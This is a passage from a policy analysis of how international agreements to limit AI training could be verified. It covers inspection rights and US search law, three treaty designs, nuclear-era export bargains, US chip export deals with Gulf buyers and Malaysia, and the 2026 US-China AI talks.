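Triggers based on usage data would also help least with hidden data centres, where challenge inspections matter most. Such sites send no usage data to an international monitor, although their electricity use might reveal them. A trigger also wouldn't remove the need for consent, since the host government would still decide whether to let inspectors in. The Additional Protocol may be a better model. Under it, the IAEA's own staff decide which questions justify a visit. They can weigh an alarm against other evidence, and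 no state has to make a public accusation.

Inspectors can avoid the problem by staying permanently at a few known places. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Permanent inspection would suit chip factories better than data centres because there are few chip factories.

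Any of these arrangements needs inspectors who understand what they are inspecting. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also makes its inspectors leave after seven years, so it already loses experienced people.

### Getting into a private building

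After a government agrees to inspections, its own law may still prevent them. In the United States, the Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that even workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if a company refuses to let them in. It has made exceptions for a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing and mining, but data centres have no comparable history of regulation.

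The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 governs international inspections of American chemical plants. The government first asks the owner for permission. If the owner refuses a *routine* inspection, the government can get an administrative warrant by showing a judge that the treaty covers the plant and that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) chose it under the agreed rules. It does not need to suspect the company of anything. For a *challenge* inspection, it needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) leads the American team that hosts OPCW inspectors at commercial plants.

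The same approach would make routine visits to data centres fairly easy to arrange, but challenge inspections would be much harder. If China accused an American company of a secret training run but would not share its evidence, a judge would have little basis for a criminal warrant. Under the convention, the host of a challenge inspection must allow the greatest access it can, "taking into account any constitutional obligations" on property and searches. The Additional Protocol has a similar allowance for some private workshops, but a state that cannot provide access must try to answer the IAEA's question another way.

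The Act also lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The convention gives its members no such right, and arms control specialists warned that other countries would copy the exception. No challenge inspection has tested the exception. An AI treaty with the same clause would let each government exempt any data centre it chose.

The penalties would need updating too. The 1998 Act set a maximum fine of $25,000 for each day that someone unlawfully obstructed an inspection. A company that rents out 10,000 H100s at $2 an hour takes in $480,000 a day, so it could treat the fine as a business expense. Losing its licence to operate would be a more serious threat.

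Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it, so a Chinese inspector might need a licence to learn how an American cluster works. The rules already exempt the OPCW's official inspections, and Congress could extend that exemption to AI inspections. Customers' data need separate protection. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) suggests limiting what verifiers collect to a few essentials, such as snapshots of a model's weights or whether a training run has passed a threshold. Including weights is a poor choice because of the damage a leak would do.

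Inspectors who have the right to enter a site may still lack the power to make the company help them. Bernabei and colleagues recall that in 2016 the FBI demanded Apple's help in unlocking an attacker's iPhone. The FBI found someone else to break into the phone before a court could hear the dispute, so nobody knows whether Apple would have had to comply. A law on AI inspections would have to state plainly that operators must run the monitoring software, keep the records and explain them.

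### Three designs for AI inspectors

Three proposals would combine these powers differently. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, backed by a Secure Chips Agreement among the countries that supply advanced chips. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" that would let authorities stop very large training runs.

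| | Belfield | Draft treaty | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | The agency's auditors, where member states allow them | Inspectors from the parties, above all the United States and China | Inspectors appointed by an international body or national regulators, and certified private auditors |
| Where | The largest clusters, and chip suppliers | Every site with more than 16 H100-equivalents, and suspected sites | Chip factories, large data centres and suspected sites |
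| On what trigger | Random selection | None at declared sites, where checks are continuous; credible evidence elsewhere | A schedule, a surprise visit, or a challenge by a state |
| After a refusal | The country cannot import advanced chips | Sanctions, surrender of hardware or, as a last resort, sabotage or military action | Revoked licences, disabled chips, export bans and sanctions |

Belfield's agency would have the weakest right of entry. It would start with remote checks, and its auditors might later examine randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. Belfield treats these visits as a long-term goal, since the IAEA took thirteen years to agree its own inspection model. The threat to withhold chips from a country that refuses inspection is more credible than the responses in the other designs, because supplier countries already know how to do it. But a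 country that refuses would keep the chips it has, and Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies and exclude China.

The draft treaty would give inspectors far more power. Within 120 days, each party would have to gather its larger clusters into declared sites, list the chips and then update the list at least every 90 days. Private companies could keep their chips, although some owners of small clusters would have to move their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Any training run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country's inspectors could refuse. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

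For suspected sites, the draft requires access within 24 hours and allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site until inspectors get access. Access would be much faster than under the chemical treaty, but inspections would be much easier to block. The draft's Executive Council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and would have to approve every challenge inspection by consensus, so each could block an inspection of itself. The draft relies on American and Chinese intelligence to compensate for this. It forbids all parties to interfere with satellites and similar means of verification, a ban that the Uppsala team found only in bilateral treaties.

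Two versions of the treaty differ on who should do the checking. In *Article VII*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, an international agency verifies how the chips are used. In the November draft, the parties do much of this themselves and a technical body coordinates them. This arrangement may suit two rivals that trust only their own inspectors, but smaller countries would have reason to see it as the United States and China supervising everyone else.

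The draft also asks parties not to retaliate if another party uses "necessary and proportionate" force against a forbidden AI project in their territory. A nuclear-armed state seems unlikely to keep that promise.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose giving each chip a licence for a fixed number of operations, after which it would stop or slow down sharply. If an owner kept inspectors out, an authority could refuse to renew the licence. This would work without access to the site, even if the chips had no internet connection. But a skilled owner might defeat a version that relies on the chip's existing low-level software, and a tamper-resistant version needs years of development. Governments would also be giving the authority the power to stop or slow their own data centres, which China would be unlikely to accept from a body that Washington could influence.

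### What depends on who owns the chips

The nuclear and chemical treaties do not limit inspection to state property. Governments can require private owners to keep inventories, admit routine inspectors and install monitoring equipment, and can make these requirements conditions of a licence. The American nuclear regulator already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, as the draft treaty's commentary notes. A licensing system for large data centres would also make it easier to argue in court that they are a closely regulated industry.

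Powers that involve speed or force are easier to use on chips the government owns than on private ones. An army can open its own warehouse and move the chips or switch them off on a minister's order. For private chips, the government may need a warrant and may owe the owner compensation. The draft treaty's commentary suggests that the United States could gather private chips into monitored sites through its power to take property for public purposes at a fair price. This is legally plausible but could be slow, and the 120-day deadline leaves little time for lawsuits.

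Inspectors face more secrecy, however, when the state owns the chips. North Korea kept inspectors out by calling its buildings military, and the American president can invoke national security to do the same. The draft treaty also gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites. A government planning to cheat would therefore do better to put its chips on a military base than to leave them with a cloud company whose licence requires inspections.

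Some proposals would keep foreign inspectors off private premises. Belfield describes one by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which an international organisation would certify each country's regulation and national authorities would inspect companies. This would be easier to reconcile with search law, but it works only among governments that trust one another's regulators.

To enter a data centre, inspectors need the consent of the country it is in, even if a foreign company uses the chips. When a Shanghai company rents chips from an Indonesian owner in Indonesia, only Indonesia can admit inspectors to the data centre, though China could order the company to hand over records. An agreement between the United States and China would not cover such sites unless the host countries joined.

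Taiwan is a special case because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips there, but most governments do not recognise the island as a state. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it admits nuclear inspectors from the IAEA under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. The draft treaty's commentary proposes a similar arrangement for chips, which Beijing would have to tolerate.

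## Why would states and companies accept verification?

Governments and companies accept checks mostly when they get something valuable in return. Countries that accepted nuclear checks got reactors and fuel. For AI chips, the reward is an American export licence, and buyers in the Gulf have accepted security terms to get one. The United States and China cannot make the same trade with each other, because neither needs the other's permission for most of its chips. Each would have to accept checks in return for checks on the other. Public accounts of their talks in late 2026 do not mention verification.

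### The nuclear bargain

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept safeguards. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the other members promised to help them develop it. Suppliers asked less of countries that stayed outside the treaty. Most required safeguards only on the items they sold, so a country could run an inspected foreign reactor next to an uninspected one of its own.

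In April 1992, a year after inspectors began to uncover Iraq's secret programme, the Nuclear Suppliers Group closed this gap. Its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that had put all their nuclear material under safeguards. The five recognised nuclear powers and existing contracts were exempt.

The United States had already tried imposing this condition alone, with poor results. It had supplied two reactors at Tarapur in India and their fuel. After a 1978 American law made comprehensive safeguards a condition of supply, India refused them and France took over the fuel supply. When France later adopted the same condition, China supplied the fuel, followed by Russia. The reactors kept running, and India never accepted comprehensive safeguards.

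In 2008, largely at American urging, the suppliers exempted India from the 1992 condition. India, which had the largest market of the main holdouts, put only 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards. Pakistan and Israel have not accepted comprehensive safeguards either. The condition helped hold countries to a bargain they had already made, but it did not persuade the main holdouts to accept comprehensive safeguards.

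### Can chips be traded on the same terms?

Today's chip deals resemble the nuclear trade before 1992, because they cover only the chips that the United States licenses. A buyer could keep Huawei chips in the next building without telling anyone. An equivalent of the 1992 condition would require a country to declare all its large data centres, whoever made their chips, before anyone there could import American chips. Only a few supplier governments would have to agree, since the United States and its partners control most of the supply.

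Suppliers can back the bargain with a threat to cut off supply, but that threat is weaker for chips than for reactor fuel. A reactor without fresh fuel has to shut down within a couple of years, but a chip keeps working after its supplier stops selling to the owner. The owner only falls behind gradually, as others buy newer chips.

The reward for accepting verification is also less certain than under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Treaty members can cite a right to peaceful nuclear energy, even if suppliers sometimes interpret it narrowly, but nobody has a right to buy Nvidia's chips, and the US government can change the terms at any time.

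### Validated end users

| Buyer | What it accepted | What it received | Public evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre with validated end-user status | Reports twice a year, on-site reviews, limits on customers | Chips without a separate licence for each export | No published reports |
| G42 (UAE) and Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Security and reporting requirements | Permission to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each | For G42, an account by consultants who worked on its system |
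| Malaysia | Permit rule in 2025; disclosure law planned | Continued access, but with licences required since November 2026 | Little: the government does not know who imports the chips |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the validated end-user scheme for data centres in October 2024. Under its terms (Federal Register, 2024), an applicant must normally list its current and potential customers, describe its security and explain how much compute each use requires. Officials also consider whether the applicant's government has given the United States assurances about the safe use of the chips. Data centres in China and other countries under American arms embargoes cannot apply.

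Twice a year, an approved company reports its chip inventory, when the chips arrived, how it is using them, and who its customers are and what they do. It must let American officials review these records on site. It may not pass the chips to anyone else, and may move them within the country only to another of its approved sites. BIS can limit how much computing power the company provides to particular customers, and suspend or revoke its approval. Of the existing arrangements for chips, this one is the closest to a safeguards declaration, because the reports cover where the chips are, who holds them, who uses them and for what.

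BIS designed the scheme to be small, expecting only ten applications. It said its regulations would list each approved data centre by name and location. But the rule does not provide for publishing the companies' reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has complied.

The conditions also end if the United States stops requiring a licence for that type of chip, even for chips an approved company already holds. Nuclear material, by contrast, normally stays under safeguards until someone uses it up, dilutes it beyond practical use or transfers it out of the country. A treaty could not rely on conditions that end when the seller's government revises its export list, because old chips can still be combined into a large cluster.

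### Approval for the Gulf

In November 2025 the United States approved chip sales to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, a Saudi start-up. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Even if these chips were no faster than Nvidia's B200, each company's allowance would equal about 80,000 H100s. That many H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks at full speed.

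G42 and Humain had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". BIS was still "engaging" with them about those requirements when the Commerce Department announced the approval (Pietsch, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, 2025). The Emirati government also valued the approval politically, and its ambassador called it a milestone in the country's partnership with the United States (The National, *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2025).

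*Verifying the Stack* (2026), by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, gives the fullest account of how such terms work in practice. It presents two projects as proof that strict security and fast deployment are compatible. One is Shaheen III, a supercomputer at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, whose operators built the checks around the conditions of the American export licence. Its GPU section ranked 22nd in the world in June 2026. The other is a controlled computing environment at G42 that the US government has validated. G42 has used it to develop Arabic and medical AI models.

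Alvarez & Marsal discloses that it is the approved outside security consultant for the Saudi project, and that its team helped design G42's system while at another firm. Its evidence mostly concerns performance. A high ranking shows that a supercomputer is fast, and a finished model shows that developers could work under the restrictions, but neither rules out that a forbidden customer used the chips. The consultancy also acknowledges that the projects had unusual advantages, including individually negotiated licences and support from heads of state, which the next buyers are unlikely to have.

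### Malaysia's rules

Malaysia took on the work of checking chip shipments before it had the records to do it. In March 2025, then trade minister Tengku Zafrul Aziz said the US had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Malay Mail's *Malaysia to boost export controls following US scrutiny* (2025) links the request to a fraud case in Singapore over servers worth $390 million. Investigators had found no evidence that the servers reached the Malaysian data centre named as their destination.

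In July 2025 Malaysia, which then faced a 25% American tariff, introduced a permit rule for American AI chips. Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* quotes an analyst who thought the ministry was trying to avoid chip export controls. Wong reports that the rule covered chips entering or leaving the country, but Malaysia's digital minister later described it as covering export, transit and transshipment, which would leave out chips imported for use in Malaysia.

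Later events fit the narrower description. On 1 December 2026 the current trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, he has asked Washington for a list of the importers. BIS should soon have better data to share, because the November 2026 rule requires either a licence or monthly reports for advanced chips going to Malaysia.

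On 12 November, Johari announced a disclosure law that would require data centres to report their electricity use, the number of GPUs they import, and who operates them and where. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that 55 of the country's 117 approved projects are already running, so the register would begin with a stock of uncounted chips. Johari also offered to confirm facts for the American authorities on request.

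The plan has large gaps. It applies only to GPUs under American export controls, and the government does not expect to present the bill until 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). The ministry does not yet have details about operators' Chinese customers. Most operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, and a company that rents out only space and power may not know who uses the servers in its building.

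Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that the minister did not say whether operators would have to report serial numbers or admit inspectors. Electricity data could not replace either, because different numbers and types of chips can draw the same power. The H100 is rated at 700 watts and the B200 at 1,000, so 10 megawatts could power about 14,300 H100s or 10,000 B200s. Cooling and idle time make the count even less certain.

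Malaysia's cooperation has not protected it from tighter controls. Sixteen months after the permit rule, BIS put the country on the list of five that need licences for advanced chips. Pressure still prompted Malaysia to act. On 12 November, Johari said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of the Singapore company Megaspeed. By 18 November, two days after BIS released its rule, Malaysia was investigating the unit, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, so it has a lot to lose. But a government that expects tougher terms whatever it does has less reason to look hard for violations that might embarrass it.

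### Why China objected to tracking

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The dispute resumed in December, after Nvidia had developed the location software it now offers as Fleet Intelligence. Security specialists quoted by TRT World said location checks need not expose customers' data or weaken the chip.

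The regulator did not publish evidence of a backdoor, but Beijing has reason to worry about where tracking could lead. Alvarez & Marsal reports that the Chip Security Act's sponsor envisages chips that work only under a time-limited licence, which someone other than the buyer could renew or revoke. The bill doesn't require this, but a buyer who accepts a location check today may expect the next version to include an off switch.

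Tracking is probably not the main reason Chinese companies buy few Nvidia chips. American officials have licensed the H200 for some Chinese customers, and Nvidia's check that a chip is genuine does not work on that generation. Yet in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Fear of tracking and support for domestic suppliers both discourage purchases, so removing the tracking would be unlikely to bring many Chinese buyers back.

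### When buyers can go elsewhere

Stricter terms give more assurance about each chip they cover, but they may cover fewer chips. Let *a* be the share of demand from buyers who accept the terms, and *m* the share of their chips that they could misuse without the checks revealing it. Let *q* be the share of the refusing buyers' demand that another supplier can meet. The share of demand that ends up as chips outside effective control is

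*a* × *m* + (1 − *a*) × *q*

Suppose buyers want a million chips. Under light terms, buyers accounting for 95% of demand accept, but the checks miss misuse of 20% of their chips. Under strict terms, buyers accounting for only 70% of demand accept, but the checks miss misuse of only 5% of their chips. Which terms work better depends on the other supplier.

| Refused demand met elsewhere | Chips outside control, light terms | Chips outside control, strict terms |
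|---|---|---|
| 10% | 195,000 | 65,000 |
| 62% | 221,000 | 221,000 |
| 90% | 235,000 | 305,000 |

The percentages are invented, but they show why Tarapur went badly for the United States. India could get all the fuel it needed elsewhere, so the American condition only changed who sold India the fuel.

The chip market is now closer to the first row of the table. Huawei's output goes to China, so buyers elsewhere who refuse American terms can get few comparable chips, apart from smuggled ones. If Huawei's production grows as the company hopes, those buyers will have more alternatives, and strict terms will be harder to impose in 2030 than they are now.

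Some customers can already avoid deciding whether to accept verification by renting AI services instead of buying chips. In April 2026 Huawei's cloud business extended its AI model service to nine more countries, according to Alvarez & Marsal. They include Saudi Arabia, the UAE and four of the five countries that BIS singled out in November (Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil).

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American unpredictability also drives buyers away. Washington dropped the AI diffusion rule and relaxed its controls on the H200 while Congress worked on tighter ones, which makes it hard for US partners to plan long term. The article advises them to be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models.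 Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that day, including foreign customers who had followed every rule.

Buyers may therefore care more about stable terms than lenient ones. A government could accept frequent inspections if passing them guaranteed its chip supply for ten years. The United States has not offered anything like that.

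### What companies stand to gain and lose

Sellers and cloud companies would do much of the verification, and their first concern is how intrusive it would be. Of the three checks that Avellar and Grunewald consider highly effective, only timing a chip's reply to a signal is not invasive. An inspection requires outsiders to enter the building, and a random recall requires the owner to remove chips from working servers. Of the three, Nvidia chose to build the timing check.

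Cloud companies find it harder to keep customers' trust when officials want to know who uses the chips. A company that reveals its clients may break its contracts with them and may help a rival if the list leaks. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted by The Jakarta Post, wants Malaysia to set up a secure, confidential reporting channel first. The national authorities that handle chemical companies' declarations offer a model, but they do not ask for the names of everyone who uses a plant.

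The risk of fines and prosecution gives companies a reason to accept checks. In February 2026 the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay BIS $252 million over illegal exports, the second-largest civil penalty in the agency's history. Prosecutors can also charge executives personally, as they did in the Super Micro indictment. A company with a record of independent audits can argue more convincingly that it did not know about a diversion.

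But verification can also create liability, because a location tool could give a seller the "knowledge" of a violation that makes it responsible after a resale. If 200 chips in Johor stop reporting their location, a company that runs such a tool must act on the warning, while a competitor without one receives no warning to act on. Lawmakers could remove this disincentive by requiring all sellers to use the tool, or by treating companies leniently when they promptly report what they find.

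The main commercial argument for verification is that it could open markets. Alvarez & Marsal claims that companies that build in security from the start deploy faster because they avoid enforcement actions and delays. This is plausible where companies would otherwise get no licence, as in the Gulf, but less convincing where they could sell freely anyway. The consultancy also has a financial interest in the claim, since it sells this kind of work.

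The November 2026 rule offers a clearer incentive, since its licence exemption gives American companies an advantage over local rivals in the five listed countries in exchange for monthly reports. However, President Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he carried that out, the companies that benefit from the exemption could no longer build in those countries.

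### Two countries that nobody can cut off

Withholding chips cannot force the United States to accept inspections, since its own companies design most of them and its allies make them. China is more vulnerable, but it has already lost legal access to the best American chips and has responded by building up its own supply. On 20 November, Trump said, "If we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." China has some leverage through its exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, which it restricted in 2025 in response to American tariffs. Both governments have used such restrictions to bargain over trade, but not over inspections.

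Any checks between the two governments would have to be reciprocal. They would need a rule that each wants the other to keep, such as a limit on training, because otherwise there would be nothing to verify. They would also have to make their declarations at the same time, because a side that declared its data centres first would reveal targets for spies and saboteurs before it learned anything in return. They could exchange a few declarations at a time, with each side continuing only if the last exchange went well.

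The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, by Epoch AI's estimate, so equal numbers of inspections would give China less assurance than the United States. If each country received 20 inspections a year, the average inspection in the United States would have to account for about seven times as much computing power as one in China. China would probably ask for more inspections, or for checks in proportion to computing power, and American companies would bear most of the burden.

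Neither government has a strong reason to make this trade yet. The leading country gives up the most by accepting a limit, and Trump has rejected the idea on those grounds. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, and a limit would take away that chance.

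Both governments could become more willing to accept verification if they came to believe that an uncontrolled AI system in either country might harm them. Each would then gain from knowing what the other was training. Trump has hinted at this worry, saying that the technology "may be too super".

### The talks of September and November 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using Trump's preferred name for AI. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent described the agenda on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to share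 best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper also reported that two Chinese ministries opposed the new American rule on remote access to chips. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he did not say what they would be.

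None of these accounts mentions inspections, chip declarations or any other form of verification. McGuire thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. The incident channel depends on each side reporting its own accidents, and neither side could discover what the other had left out.

The channel could still create institutions that verification would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to pass on and employ technical staff to handle them. An office set up for this work could later collect declarations about chips, as national authorities do for nuclear material and chemicals.

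The most specific promise to come out of Shenzhen would be hard to verify. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. Counting chips would not help, because the same computers can be used either to advise a general or to make decisions in the general's place. Inspectors would have to examine military software and chains of command, which both countries guard far more closely than their commercial data centres.
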